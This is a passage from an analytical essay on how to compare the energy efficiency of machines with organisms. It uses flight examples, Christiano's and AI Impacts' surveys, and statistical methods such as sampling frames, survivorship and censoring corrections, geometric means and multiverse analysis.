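The Neptune, the first aeroplane to fly farther than the godwit in one direction, was also slightly more efficient, with a gap of −0.1 OOM. Both figures ignore the wind and the Neptune's is a rough estimate, but the gap could hardly have been very different, because a petrol-burning machine with a tenth of the godwit's efficiency would need more than a thousand times its own weight in fuel to go as far. Nobody can build that, so a machine that matches the bird's range has to be nearly as efficient as the bird.

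Other capabilities allow much larger gaps. An engineer can get more speed or lifting power by using a bigger engine and more fuel, as early racing pilots did. The size of the gap at parity therefore depends partly on which capability the analyst picks. The gap will be small if wasting energy makes the job impossible, but the first machine may be very wasteful if someone can pay for the extra energy.

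The formula does not apply to solar aircraft because they collect energy as they fly, which also makes their efficiency hard to state. AI Impacts' score for the Zephyr uses a distance of 56,000 km and a duration of 26 days, but the flight that covered that distance, in 2022, lasted about 64 days. Assuming one battery charge a day, correcting the duration lowers the score from 4.3 to about 1.7 kg·m/J.

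### Which animal sets the standard

The godwit's 0.36 kg·m/J puts it between the Vimy and the Mustang, far below the albatross. Smaller migrants do worse. Hedenström estimates that a ruby-throated hummingbird burns 2% of its body mass an hour, nearly five times the godwit's rate. If it flies at 40 km/h, its transport efficiency is about 0.05 kg·m/J. Although all three birds are famous for long journeys, the Wright Flyer is then 0.1 OOM behind the hummingbird, 0.9 behind the godwit and 1.7 behind the albatross.

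The best species is the natural choice for showing what evolution can achieve. But there are about 11,000 species of bird, and picking the best of so many will tend to favour birds over a handful of aeroplanes. Which species is best also depends on what is being measured, and combining the albatross's economy, the godwit's range and the swift's endurance would produce a reference organism that doesn't exist.

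A typical species avoids both problems and suits the question of how engineers compare with evolution's ordinary work. The difference can be modest once size is held constant. Hedenström fitted a line to measurements of birds in cruising flight:

power (W) = 53.65 × body mass (kg)^0.74

Hedenström put the godwit's power at 11.4 W, which at his burn rate implies a mid-flight mass of about 0.25 kg. The line for typical birds gives 19 W at that mass, so using a typical bird instead would lower the gap by only about 0.2 OOM. Hedenström found nothing extraordinary in the godwit's design. Its wings are moderately slender and its body is well streamlined. It also shrinks its digestive organs before it leaves, which reduces the weight it has to carry.

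Matching by size is the fairest method when the machine is meant to take the animal's place. The model plane that crossed the Atlantic, the Spirit of Butt's Farm, averaged 3.8 kg. A typical bird of that weight would use about 144 W by Hedenström's line, and at 17 m/s its transport efficiency would be 0.45. The model plane's efficiency was 0.12, which is 0.6 OOM worse than this bird's and 1.3 OOM worse than the albatross's. Piloted aircraft can't be matched by size because the heaviest flying birds weigh only about 20 kg.

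It is tempting to assume that whichever animal the analyst picks, evolution has at least perfected it. Walters, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical morphospace reveals mixed optimisation of the avian wing planform*, tested that assumption on the outlines of 1,139 bird wings from 36 of the 41 living orders. Earlier studies mostly compared real wings with one another. The team, at the University of Bristol, instead used a computer to generate a grid of 506 possible outlines that went 20% beyond the range found in nature. They threw out 75 whose edges crossed and scored the rest on four properties:

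- aspect ratio, which is the square of the wing's length divided by its area, as a guide to the cost of travel
- how much of the wing's area lies towards the tip, as a guide to manoeuvrability
- how readily the wing becomes unstable when it pitches, as a guide to agility
- the angle of the tip, which trades lift against drag

They placed the real wings on the map only after this, then measured how far each group fell short of the best outline for its way of flying. For combinations of properties, they ranked the outlines by how well each balanced the competing demands.

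Birds that catch insects in the air came within 10% of the best wing outline for their combination of skills, and hummingbirds came closer. Penguins, which fly underwater, averaged 83% on agility. Albatrosses and other ocean soarers reached 65% of the best score for aspect ratio, and about 60% on the combination of manoeuvrability and low drag that the team thought suited them. Most songbirds fell short on every measure. Benton Walters, the lead author, said that for many birds "good enough is good enough", according to the University of Bristol's *Most birds have not evolved optimal wing-shapes for flight, study finds*.

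An albatross uses the same wings to soar, turn into the wind, take off and land at its nest. Longer, thinner wings would cut drag but make take-off and landing harder, and an albatross has to land to breed. Landing therefore limits the shape of the wing, even though it takes up a tiny part of the bird's life. Walters and colleagues add that some birds also use their wings to signal to mates, which may pull the shape further from what flying alone would favour.

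A wind-tunnel study of the European nightjar observed this trade-off in the airflow. The bird migrates long distances but hunts by flying slowly and hovering. *Nightjars trade off cruising speed efficiency for hovering capabilities* (2026) reports that, at cruising speed, each of its broad, slotted wing tips shed two vortices instead of the usual one, and the wing produced lift less efficiently. The proposed interpretation is that the same tips help the nightjar in slow flight.

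The Bristol result is limited because the team measured flat outlines of fully spread wings, which a flapping bird holds for only a small part of each beat. They also left out body size, because an imaginary wing has no body. They say their method probably underrates condors and other birds with slotted tips. The score for aspect ratio also depends on where the grid ends, since the best wing on that measure is the most slender one in the grid, so a wider grid would have lowered every albatross's score.

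A wing can fall well short of the best outline without wasting much energy. Suppose, as a rough guess, that a score of 65% meant an aspect ratio 65% of the best one. In the simple model of flight used for the albatross and the 747, the lift-to-drag ratio of a wing of fixed area rises with the square root of its aspect ratio. The perfect wing's lift-to-drag ratio would then be √(1/0.65) ≈ 1.24 times higher, a difference of about 0.1 OOM. By comparison, choosing the hummingbird instead of the albatross moved the Flyer's gap by 1.6 OOM.

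So the study helps more with interpreting the difference between machine and animal than with measuring it. A machine that beats the albatross on economy has beaten an animal that also has to do other things. A better test of how well evolution can do at one job would be to compare a specialist, such as a hummingbird for hovering, with a machine doing the same job.

### Parity of a key input

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, proposed a different moment of parity, when machines match organisms on a key input. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, he imagines an argument in the late 1800s. Shorty, an optimist, expects flying machines within a few years of engines delivering more power per kilogram than bird muscle. Longs, a sceptic, replies that nobody knows which variables matter, because nobody knows how birds soar without flapping or steer without crashing. In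 Kokotajlo's account, Shorty was right, and flight followed after engines reached parity with muscle in power per kilogram.

A practical advantage of this kind of parity is that a forecaster could watch the gap close, since engineers can measure an engine years before anyone has an aeroplane to put it in.

Kokotajlo says he began with a hunch and looked up the Flyer's engine only halfway through his first draft. He then hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to find the power and weight of as many early engines as possible, mainly from before 1910. A graph of the data showed that the power-to-weight ratio of engines improved over time and reached that of bird muscle at about the time of the first flights. He concluded that progress in engines determined the decade in which the aeroplane was invented, although insight and experiment determined who invented it.

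Kokotajlo acknowledges that the data are thin. Nanjajjar found no figures for many of the engines they had heard about. Most of the steam engines are plotted using the weight of the whole locomotive. Kokotajlo guesses that the engine was half of that weight, in which case those points should be twice as high. The line for birds is based on the muscles of one species. Kokotajlo argues that doubling or halving it would leave the picture basically the same, which is probably fair for a claim about decades.

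Whether bird muscle is the right line is harder to settle. The power an aeroplane needs depends on its weight, speed and lift-to-drag ratio, so the engine has to supply at least

power per kg of engine = *g* × speed / (lift-to-drag ratio × propeller efficiency × engine's share of the weight)

With values close to the Flyer's (a speed of 13 m/s, a lift-to-drag ratio of 6, a propeller that is 75% efficient and an engine that makes up a quarter of the weight), the engine must produce about 113 W/kg. The Wrights' engine produced about 9 kW and weighed roughly 80 kg, or about 110 W/kg. This figure is within the range of 50 to 350 W/kg that Burden and colleagues collected for muscle, as Kokotajlo's argument predicts. But no term in the formula depends on birds. An airframe with twice the lift-to-drag ratio would have needed only half the engine power per kilogram, and could have flown years sooner.

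The clearest example is the pedal-powered Gossamer Albatross of 1979, which flew even though human muscle, by Kokotajlo's own estimate, delivers about a tenth as much power per kilogram as bird muscle. A machine can therefore fly without matching birds in power per kilogram, provided it has either a strong engine or a very good airframe. In 1903 nobody had the materials to build such an airframe.

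A strong engine was not enough either. In the same year, Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had an engine that gave about 410 W/kg, nearly four times as much as the Wrights'. His aeroplane crashed into the Potomac twice, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. This fits Kokotajlo's division between who and when. Engines well above the line and engines near the bottom of it were available in the same year, so the input fixed the date only loosely. Langley had already flown a steam-powered model for about a kilometre in 1896. If an unmanned machine counts as powered flight, the date moves back seven years.

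Kokotajlo chose his variable before he had the data, but the outcome had been known for more than a century, so his choice doesn't show that anyone could have named the key input beforehand. George Cayley, an English pioneer of aeronautics, did name it beforehand. He wrote in 1809 that flight needed only a power source that produced more power for its weight than animal muscle, which is almost exactly Shorty's criterion. Cayley also thought that success would come soon, but it took 94 years.

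Other experts named different variables. In 1891 Langley argued that existing engines were already good enough. Wilbur Wright told an audience of engineers in Chicago in 1901 that the problems of wings and power were partly solved, and that the great remaining difficulty was balance and steering. Wright was the most successful aircraft designer of the day, but on Kokotajlo's account, someone who consulted him then, two years before the first powered flight, would have watched the wrong variable. A fair test of the method would have to start from lists of candidate variables made before the outcome, and count how often the favourite set the date.

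Input parity also doesn't directly measure the efficiency gap. Kokotajlo argues that with engines a hundred times more powerful for their weight, engineers could fly extremely simple and inefficient designs. If so, the gap at the first flight depends on whether power or understanding comes first. The first machine will be crude and inefficient if engineers have plenty of power but little understanding of flight, but it has to be efficient if their understanding is ahead of the power available, as it was for the builders of the Gossamer Albatross.

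Kokotajlo goes too far, however, in writing that birds as inefficient as planes would be disabled. The AI Impacts figures he cites rate the monarch butterfly below the Mustang, the Airbus A320 and the 747 on transport efficiency. A godwit as efficient as a 747 would fly farther than a real godwit. His claim is much closer to the truth for the planes of 1903. He calls his case weak evidence and would like someone to examine other inventions with an obvious biological counterpart to see whether flight was typical.

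## Choosing which technologies to compare

Kokotajlo built his case on flight alone and wanted someone to examine other inventions. The result will depend heavily on which inventions they pick. Nobody can check a claim that machines are typically 2–3 orders of magnitude less efficient than organisms without knowing which population of technologies it covers. A sampling frame defines that population by listing all the cases from which an analyst draws the ones to compare. Readers and the analyst both need the frame to see which cases were left out. If the analyst measures 7 tasks from a frame of 60, readers can ask about the other 53.

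### How the two surveys chose their cases

Christiano gave no rule for choosing his seven technologies and seems to have used whatever examples were readily available. He also considered some that he left out of his table, such as artificial lungs, which he expected to be within a few orders of magnitude of real ones in operation, but he had no figures for them. He left out most liver functions because nobody understood them well enough to copy them, and he worried that the least understood functions would tend to be the hardest. If so, leaving them out makes machines look better than they are.

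AI Impacts came closer to a sampling frame with its list of 32 candidate problems, for which it planned to collect the best solutions it could "readily find". The index of its wiki shows that the published work stopped at flight, so about 30 of the 32 problems have no data.

The list would need changes even to serve as a sampling frame. Eight of its entries are about moving around or keeping balance, while "liver function" is a single entry that covers dozens of jobs. A random draw would select movement a quarter of the time, only because the list divides movement more finely. Cleaning blood and computing are missing, so a draw could never select two of Christiano's seven technologies. However, AI Impacts offered the list only as a set of examples.

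AI Impacts chose its flight cases partly on "judgments about possible high energy efficiencies", although efficiency was what it set out to measure. This is a good way to look for the most efficient designs, but it can't show how efficient a typical design is.

### Cases that never enter the survey

A survey of efficiency at parity can include only machines that have matched organisms' performance, which excludes running robots. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026) reports that even robots with wheels on their legs are much slower than animals. Hard tasks seem likely to have larger efficiency gaps, and if they tend to, leaving them out makes machines look more efficient compared with organisms than they are. There are exceptions, such as long-distance flight, where the first aeroplane to fly farther than a godwit had to be about as efficient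 as the bird.

Statisticians call this survivorship bias. In finance they can measure it by looking up the funds that closed. *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026) cites estimates that studies of surviving mutual funds overstate returns by 1–2% a year. At 1.4% a year, the error grows to about a third over two decades. Nobody keeps a register of abandoned machines that would allow the same calculation for technology.

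Some machines are missing because nobody tried to build them. Christiano noticed that many artificial organs would be useless if they were a hundred times less efficient than the real thing, so they attract little investment and leave nothing to measure. The heart shows how this works. By his figures it uses about 2.5 W. A replacement with a gap of 2 OOM would draw 250 W, three times as much as the whole body, and turn much of it into heat in or near the patient's chest. Batteries that store 0.2 kWh per kilogram would have to weigh

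0.25 kW × 24 hours / 0.2 kWh/kg = 30 kg

to run it for a day. With a gap of 1 OOM they would weigh 3 kg, which a patient could carry. An artificial heart that patients can live with was therefore always going to have a gap well below 2 OOM. Christiano's entry of 1–2 OOM may reveal as much about what patients can carry as about what engineers can achieve. Dialysis machines escape this limit because the patient goes to the machine and plugs it into the mains. The larger gaps that engineers would have found for other organs remain unseen, and this again flatters machines.

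As a general comparison of engineering with evolution, a survey of shared tasks favors organisms, because it gives machines no credit for tasks no organism performs, such as putting satellites into orbit. A forecaster interested in a task that some organism already does well is still right to leave out orbital flight, as long as the analyst states that the comparison covers only problems evolution has solved.

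Choosing a famous animal makes organisms look better, and choosing a record-breaking machine does the same for machines. Both are extremes, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel. AI Impacts' two animals can be paired with the nine machines scored in its summary in 18 ways. Across these pairs, the gap in transport efficiency ranges from −0.5 orders of magnitude for the monarch and the 747 to 1.7 for the albatross and the Wright Flyer.

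The animal is ahead in 14 of the 18 comparisons. *Flights of wonder*, a post announcing the finished study, sums up the result as "Evolution mostly won", which is fair for those eleven fliers. But if the team had left out the five least efficient machines, the result would have been a draw, with the albatross winning all four of its remaining comparisons and the monarch losing all four of its own.

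### Why failures leave less data

Failures are harder to find, even for an analyst who wants to include them. *From Ideas to Actions* (2026) measured this for companies that make computer chips. It found enough dated public evidence to evaluate 269 of 390 successful companies (69%), but only 232 of 942 failed ones (25%). Successes made up 29% of the full list but 54% of the companies with usable records, so someone who saw only those records would estimate a success rate nearly twice as high as the actual one. Successful companies announce funding, products and customers, while failed ones often just stop making announcements.

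Researchers who forecast the cost of technologies face the same problem, and some discuss it openly. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected data on 62 technologies, which they say they chose based on availability. They accepted any technology that kept the same unit of output and had at least ten unbroken years of figures for both cost and production, so a product that disappeared after four years couldn't qualify. They hoped that including many independent datasets would make any biases random rather than systematic, but a bigger sample doesn't remove a bias that all its members share. Their database may have such a bias, since they remark that production rarely fell significantly for any technology in it.

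*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) draws mostly on the same database and again selects technologies mainly by availability. It starts with 66 technologies and drops 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and American corn. This choice is legitimate because the paper is about technologies that improve, and it is easy to undo because the paper names all 13. Of the remaining 53, 39 are chemicals, many of them from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972.

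They also checked whether the selection mattered by removing about half of the 53 technologies at random, 10,000 times. The growth of their forecast errors kept the same shape. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on a few unusual technologies, but the check can't detect the effect of technologies that were never among the 53.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) uses 51 technologies drawn from published experience curves, which track how costs fall as production accumulates. The sample is not representative, and Lafond and colleagues warn that this limits how far their results apply elsewhere.

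Newer collections have similar limits. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) uses 29 hand-picked capabilities and includes only products that reached the market. The historical dataset described in La Follette School's *Nemet’s work informs discussions on scaling of carbon removal technologies* covers 148 technologies, but only ones that people adopted.

Technologies can be sampled from a list based on patents. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, sorted 97% of US patents into 1,757 domains, each made up of inventions that do the same job using the same body of knowledge. Researchers had reliable measurements of improvement for only about 30 of these domains, which held less than 15% of the patents. For the others, Singh and colleagues estimated the rate of improvement from how central a domain's patents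 were in the network of patent citations. These estimates are indirect, but the list at least shows how much of technology lacks reliable measurements. The comparison also needs a list of what organisms do, which patents can't provide.

### Two lists from one pool

An analyst can get almost any answer by choosing which cases to compare. The walking robot Ranger used half as much energy as a person per unit of weight and distance. According to *Minimally Actuated Walking*, robots like Honda's Asimo can use well over ten times as much as a person, even though their motors are at least three to five times as efficient as muscle. Either robot could represent walking in a survey.

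Here are two lists of five comparisons from the same pool of published figures and estimates based on them.

| Machines look close to nature | Gap (OOM) | Machines look hopeless | Gap (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight into fuel: panels and electrolyser, crops | −1.3 to −1.1 | Distance on a fixed amount of energy: model plane, monarch | 4.0 |
| Energy into movement: electric motor, muscle | −0.5 | Seeing: photodetector, eye | 3 |
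| Mass carried over a distance: 747, monarch | −0.5 | Payback on energy storage: gas plant, liver | 3 |
| Walking: Ranger, person | −0.3 | A year of cleaner blood: whole dialysis treatment, kidneys | 2.5 |
| Hovering: microhelicopter blades, hummingbird wings | 0.1 | Walking: Asimo, person | Over 1 |

The middle entry is −0.5 on the left and 3 on the right, which differ by a factor of about 3,000. Both lists include flight and walking. Each row is defensible by itself, and a reader who saw only one list would have little reason to suspect the other existed.

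Someone can compile a list like this without being dishonest. If they start from a catalogue of components, they will find the motors, struts and sensors on which machines did so well in the comparison by Burden and colleagues. *Do robots outperform humans in human-centered domains?* reaches a similar conclusion about robots' joints and links, but notes that bone and muscle heal themselves and adapt to repeated use. Starting instead from what living bodies do would probably put healing and growth near the top of the list, and machines would look far behind.

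Early results can also influence which machines and animals are compared next. AI Impacts sensibly looked for more efficient machines after its first three fliers proved about equally efficient, but if the 747 had done much better than the others, the team might have looked for more efficient animals.

### Writing the frame

The analyst does better to start from a list that someone wrote without efficiency in mind, such as the chapter headings of a physiology handbook for what bodies do and of an engineering handbook for what machines do. The analyst can turn each heading into a task, such as "remove urea from blood" in place of "kidney", merge the duplicates, and label each task as done by organisms only, machines only, or both. Tasks that only organisms do should stay on the list, since they are the easiest to leave out of a survey.

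Ready-made catalogues may save some work. *The Advanced BioTRIZ Method Based on LTE and MPV* describes BioTRIZ, which incorporates 500 biological phenomena and 270 functions to help engineers borrow ideas from nature. Such a catalogue probably favours things organisms do unusually well. *Organismal Design and Biomimetics* reports from the same line of work that technology solves problems using energy about 60% of the time and biology only 5%. A survey that drew its tasks from BioTRIZ and scored them on energy might therefore be biased towards organisms.

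The analyst also has to decide how finely to divide the tasks. Using headings of the same rank throughout is crude, but it prevents splitting movement into eight tasks while counting all the liver's functions as one.

Measuring everything on the list is unrealistic. Burden recalls that two of his co-authors set out in 2014 to compare animals and machines on every known measure of running, from single components to whole bodies. They published ten years later, after cutting the plan to a review of five subsystems and recruiting a specialist for each. That project covered only one task, so a survey of many tasks has to rely on a sample.

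A simple random draw is fair but can miss whole areas. Suppose an analyst drew eight tasks from AI Impacts' list of 32, which has two about energy supply (collecting it from sunlight and storing it). The chance of missing both is

(24 × 23) / (32 × 31) ≈ 56%

The analyst can avoid this with stratified sampling, which means sorting the tasks into groups such as movement, materials, sensing, chemistry and energy, then drawing at random within each group. This gives tasks in small groups a better chance of selection, so the analyst has to give them less weight when estimating the typical gap for the whole list.

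The analyst can use a narrower frame if the purpose calls for one, but should choose it before seeing any gaps and explain the choice. For example, *From cockroaches to tanks* fits a single relation between power, mass and speed to animals and vehicles, and it deliberately includes a broad range of off-road data because it is partly about military robots.

### Fixing the choices in advance

A random draw settles which tasks to compare, but an analyst can still steer the result through the choice of measure. With the albatross and the 747, counting the mass carried changes the gap from 5.1 OOM to 0.6. So before collecting any data, the analyst should write down for each task:

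- the job, with its amount and conditions
- the rule for choosing the organism and the machine
- the input to count, and whether to include manufacture
- what performance counts as parity
- what to do if a figure is missing or sources disagree

Publishing this plan with a date on it is called advance registration. An analyst who discovers halfway through that a measure makes no sense can still replace it, as long as they report the change in the final survey and give the result under the original plan where possible.

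Many analysts will already know roughly how a solar panel compares with a leaf when they register their measures. It helps to have one person write the measures and someone else look up the figures. Drawing the technologies at random also helps, because an analyst who expects solar panels to give a convenient result can't make sure they are included.

The survey should also account for every case it excludes. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of forecasting methods, is a useful model. Its reviewers read 327 articles in full and rejected 302 (92%) under three stated criteria. A second author then checked the selection independently. The remaining 25 articles may well be unusual, but readers can judge that for themselves because they know the criteria and the numbers.

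### Recording a case as "not yet"

If no machine has reached parity on a task that has been drawn, the analyst should keep the task and record "not yet" rather than draw a replacement. Statisticians call such a case censored, meaning that the event had not happened when they last looked but may still happen.

Deleting censored cases leaves a sample in which too many events happened early. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) demonstrates this with a simulated forecaster who knew the exact probability that each of 100,000 events would happen by its deadline. Checking the forecasts before all the deadlines had passed, and counting only events with known outcomes, made these probabilities seem too low, because the sample included events that had happened before their deadlines but excluded those still pending.

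He found the same effect on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Only 35 of 2,018 events had happened before a deadline that was still in the future, but including them raised the share of events that came true, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. He recommends using only forecasts whose deadlines have passed. For technology, an analyst could take all the tasks engineers first attempted before some date and check each one after the same number of years, whether or not a machine had succeeded.

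Here is a small invented example with five tasks:

| Task | Years from first attempt to parity | Gap at parity (OOM) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.5 |
| B | 40 | 1.0 |
| C | 60 | 2.0 |
| D | Not yet, after 100 | Unknown |
| E | Not yet, after 100 | Unknown |

If the analyst excludes technologies D and E, the median time to parity is 40 years. Including them raises it to 60, because both will certainly take longer than C. The median works here because, unlike the mean, it doesn't depend on how much longer they take.

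The median gap is harder to estimate. Without D and E, it is 1.0 OOM. If both eventually reach parity with gaps larger than C's, it will be 2.0, and if both gaps are smaller than A's, it will be 0.5. The estimate is therefore a range from 0.5 to 2.0, which other evidence can narrow. If the prototypes for D already use a thousand times as much energy as the organism and still haven't reached parity, D's gap will probably be large, although a better design could change that.

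Tasks with different starting dates need a little more arithmetic. Suppose engineers began work on D only 30 years ago. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics for the timing of events, counts D among the unmatched tasks for its first 30 years and leaves it out after that. Four of the five tasks are still unmatched after year 20. At year 40, three tasks are left in the count and one of them reaches parity, so the estimated share still unmatched is

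4/5 × 2/3 ≈ 53%

At year 60, one of the remaining two reaches parity, which halves the share to 27%. The estimated median is again 60 years.

This method assumes that tasks with short records are no harder than the others. That assumption fails for abandoned projects, because engineers tend to give up when the prospects are bad. If a company drops an artificial organ after ten years because it would need 30 kg of batteries a day, the analyst should record it as "abandoned" and give the reason. Organs that nobody has tried to replace need a separate label, because work on them has no start date.

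## Combining the cases and testing the result

An analyst who has a gap for each task will usually want one typical figure. Averaging the gaps in orders of magnitude is safer than averaging the ratios, which can favor either side depending on which way the division is done. Suppose one machine is ten times less efficient than its organism and another is ten times more efficient. Dividing the organisms' efficiency by the machines' gives 10 and 0.1, which average 5.05, so organisms look about five times better, while dividing the other way makes machines look about five times better.

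*Choosing the Right Mean* works through the same reversal with two computers, each of which comes out 5.05 times as fast as the other when it serves as the reference. The remedy, which *How not to lie with statistics* also recommends for computer benchmarks, is the geometric mean. To find it, multiply the *n* ratios together and take the *n*th root:

√(10 × 0.1) = 1

Averaging the logarithms is the same calculation, since (1 − 1) / 2 = 0 OOM.

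The choice of average matters a great deal for the six rows of Christiano's table that cover operation. The arithmetic mean of their ratios makes organisms either 720 times more efficient than machines or 1.7 times less efficient, depending on which is in the numerator. The geometric mean makes organisms 56 times more efficient either way. However, it can't predict a total. Someone paying to run one of each machine has to add up the watts, and the machine that draws the most power will account for most of the bill.

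### Recomputing Christiano's table

Taking the midpoint wherever Christiano gives a range, the six running rows (dialysis, hearts, solar conversion, processors, photodetectors and locomotion) average

(3 + 1.5 − 1 + 1.5 + 3.5 + 2) / 6 = 1.75 OOM worse

The standard deviation, which measures how widely the rows scatter around their average, is about 1.6. Leaving out solar conversion raises the average to 2.3 and lowers the standard deviation to 0.9. The three rows on building and payback average 3.3.

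Pooling all nine rows is unsound, even though the result, 2.3, falls well within Christiano's range of 2–3. Running and building gaps can only be combined through the lifetime of the device, as with the dialysis machine, and pooling also counts solar power and processors twice each.

The three building rows can reasonably be averaged because they all compare building energy per unit of performance. A payback time does this too, since it is the energy used to build something divided by its rate of output. But all three rows rely on Christiano's conversion of prices into energy, so averaging would not cancel an error in that conversion. If energy accounts for only a tenth of those prices, all three gaps shrink by 1 OOM.

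A leave-one-out test shows how far an average depends on any single case. The analyst removes each row in turn and averages the rest:

| Running row removed | Average of the other five (OOM) |
|---|---|
| Photodetector | 1.4 |
| Dialysis | 1.5 |
| Locomotion | 1.7 |
| Hearts | 1.8 |
| Processor | 1.8 |
| Solar conversion | 2.3 |

The average reaches Christiano's range only if solar conversion is excluded. An analyst could exclude it because natural selection may never have pushed leaves hard towards efficiency, but the dialysis industry may not have faced much pressure either. With both rows excluded, the average is 2.1. A reason for exclusion that the analyst finds only after seeing that a row doesn't fit also deserves less trust than one written down beforehand.

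The gap has a standard deviation of 1.6 OOM. If the six rows were a random sample from a bell curve, the usual 95% range for the next technology would run from 2.6 OOM better than nature to 6.1 OOM worse. Without solar conversion, it would run from 0.5 OOM better to 5.1 OOM worse. Neither range fits Christiano's description of the gap as "surprisingly consistent", and both may be too narrow because the rows are not a random sample.

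### Checking the table against its working

The entries also need checking against the calculations underneath them:

| Row | Table (OOM worse) | Christiano's working |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis, running | 3 | 2.5 |
| Artificial hearts, running | 1–2 | Under 1.3 |
| Solar conversion | −1 | "A little bit" better, with no figure |
| Processor, running | 1–2 | 2.5, adjusted to 1.5 |
| Photodetector, running | 3–4 | About 3 |
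| Locomotion, running | 2 | None |
| Solar payback | 4 | About 4 |
| Energy storage, payback | 2 | About 3 |
| Processor, manufacture | 4 | About 6, adjusted to 5 |

The entry for hearts goes up to 2 OOM, although Christiano expected an artificial heart to use less than 20 times the power of a natural one, a gap of less than 1.3 OOM. The 3–4 OOM for photodetectors is his figure for the Atmel sensor alone.

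His adjustment for processors is harder to follow. He starts with an estimate that the brain is about 300 times more efficient than the chip and gives three reasons why that is too high: the chip does more communication, it works at greater precision than a brain probably needs, and his figure for the brain was at the top of his range. These reasons would lower the estimate by roughly 2 orders of magnitude if applied in full, but he lowers it by 1.

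For energy storage, the calculation depends on what he calls a wild guess that a fifth of the liver's machinery can make fat. Counting the whole liver instead raises its payback time from 12 hours to 60 and reduces the gap from 3.2 to 2.5 orders of magnitude, about halfway back to the table's figure.

In the notes on locomotion, a 20 kg robot arm lifts 5 kg and a 4 kg human arm lifts 20 kg, so the robot arm lifts 1.3 OOM less per kilogram of its own mass. The smallest drone is about 300 times as wide as the smallest flying insect. The table's measure is energy cost, which neither comparison covers, so its value of 2 is best treated as a guess.

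We can now recalculate the averages from the values in the working, with dialysis corrected to 1.4. Hearts stay at 1.5 because he gives a ceiling but no estimate, and solar conversion stays at −1, which later measurements support. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Rows averaged | From the table (OOM) | From the working, kidney corrected (OOM) |
|---|---|---|
| Six running rows | 1.75 (1.6) | 1.4 (1.3) |
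| Running rows without solar conversion | 2.3 (0.9) | 1.9 (0.7) |
| Three building rows | 3.3 (1.2) | 4.0 (1.0) |
| All nine pooled | 2.3 (1.6) | 2.3 (1.7) |

The corrections lower the running average and raise the building average, moving the two kinds of gap an order of magnitude further apart. The pooled average doesn't change, so anyone who checked only that figure would conclude that the corrections made no difference. Leaving out locomotion, because there is no calculation for it, lowers the corrected running average slightly, to 1.3.

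The corrections make the running rows more alike, and they are fairly close together if solar conversion is excluded. This is the best evidence in the table for a common gap, but it comes from five rows, one of which is a guess, and the common value is closer to 2 than to 3.

The building average depends on which values and cases are included. Replacing the solar payback with the measured value, against duckweed, lowers the average from 4.0 to 3.4. Christiano also estimated building gaps of about 4 OOM for a dialysis machine and 6 for a phone camera, but left both out of his table. Adding them to his other three raises the average from 4.0 to 4.4.

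### Moving the survey to another year

A constant gap should also hold at other dates. A commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* suggested repeating the comparison for the machines of 2000 or 1950, and pointed out that the theory predicts similar rates of progress in every field.

The theory does badly in a rough test based on Christiano's own notes. He compares the V100 with a Celeron processor from 2000 and puts the real improvement in efficiency at about 3 OOM, so the gap between processors and brains, 1.5 OOM in his table, would have been about 4.5 OOM in 2000. Aeroplanes took 85 years to improve by 1.2 OOM, about a twelfth of the processors' rate. None of the cameras he looked at from the five years after 2003 clearly beat the Atmel sensor.

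Gaps that close at such different speeds can be equal in one year but not in most others. In 2018, processors happened to be about as far behind brains as artificial hearts were behind natural ones. In 2000, the gap for processors was probably a thousand times the gap for artificial hearts, unless artificial hearts improved just as fast over those years.

### Trying every defensible choice

Even when every row has been carefully checked, the average still depends on the one measure, boundary and date chosen for each technology. Multiverse analysis repeats the calculation under every defensible combination of these choices and reports all the results, which shows what other choices would have given in a way that registering the choices in advance doesn't.

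Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, applied a version of this to a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names cause more deaths, supposedly because people take them less seriously. Testing the claim involved five decisions, such as which storms to exclude as outliers and how to score a name's femininity. Simonsohn and his co-authors found 1,728 reasonable combinations of these decisions. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one fewer death to twelve more, and only 37 combinations gave statistically significant support for the claim.

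They plotted the results as a specification curve, which orders the estimates from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each estimate below it. If one choice strongly affects the estimates, its marks cluster at one end.

A small test using flight compares the albatross with an aeroplane under every combination of two measures, two boundaries and two dates of parity. The measures are distance per unit of energy and the same figure multiplied by the mass carried. One boundary counts only each flier's own fuel, and the other compares performance in still air. The dates are 1903 for the first demonstration (the Wright Flyer) and 1988 for cheap travel (the 747-400). In still air the albatross has to flap all the way, and the Flyer's distance is increased to correct for the headwind it flew into, assumed to be 9 m/s.

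| Gap (OOM) | Mass counted? | Energy boundary | Aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Yes | Still air | 747-400 |
| 0.6 | Yes | Own fuel | 747-400 |
| 0.7 | Yes | Still air | Wright Flyer |
| 1.7 | Yes | Own fuel | Wright Flyer |
| 2.3 | No | Still air | Wright Flyer |
| 3.3 | No | Own fuel | Wright Flyer |
| 4.5 | No | Still air | 747-400 |
| 5.1 | No | Own fuel | 747-400 |

The gap ranges from nothing to more than a factor of 100,000. All four results that count mass show a smaller gap than the four that don't, so the choice of measure matters most. Changing the boundary never changes the gap by more than about a factor of 10. The effect of the date depends on the measure. Between 1903 and 1988 the gap narrows if mass counts and widens if it doesn't, because aeroplanes became more efficient but also far heavier. Varying one choice at a time from a single starting point would not have shown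 this.

The median of the eight results is 2.0, but it doesn't answer any specific question. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, warn against mixing options that address different questions or that are plainly not equally good. Five either/or decisions produce 32 combinations. If one option is clearly better in each decision, only one combination (3%) is fully justified, and a summary of the whole set mostly describes the other 31.

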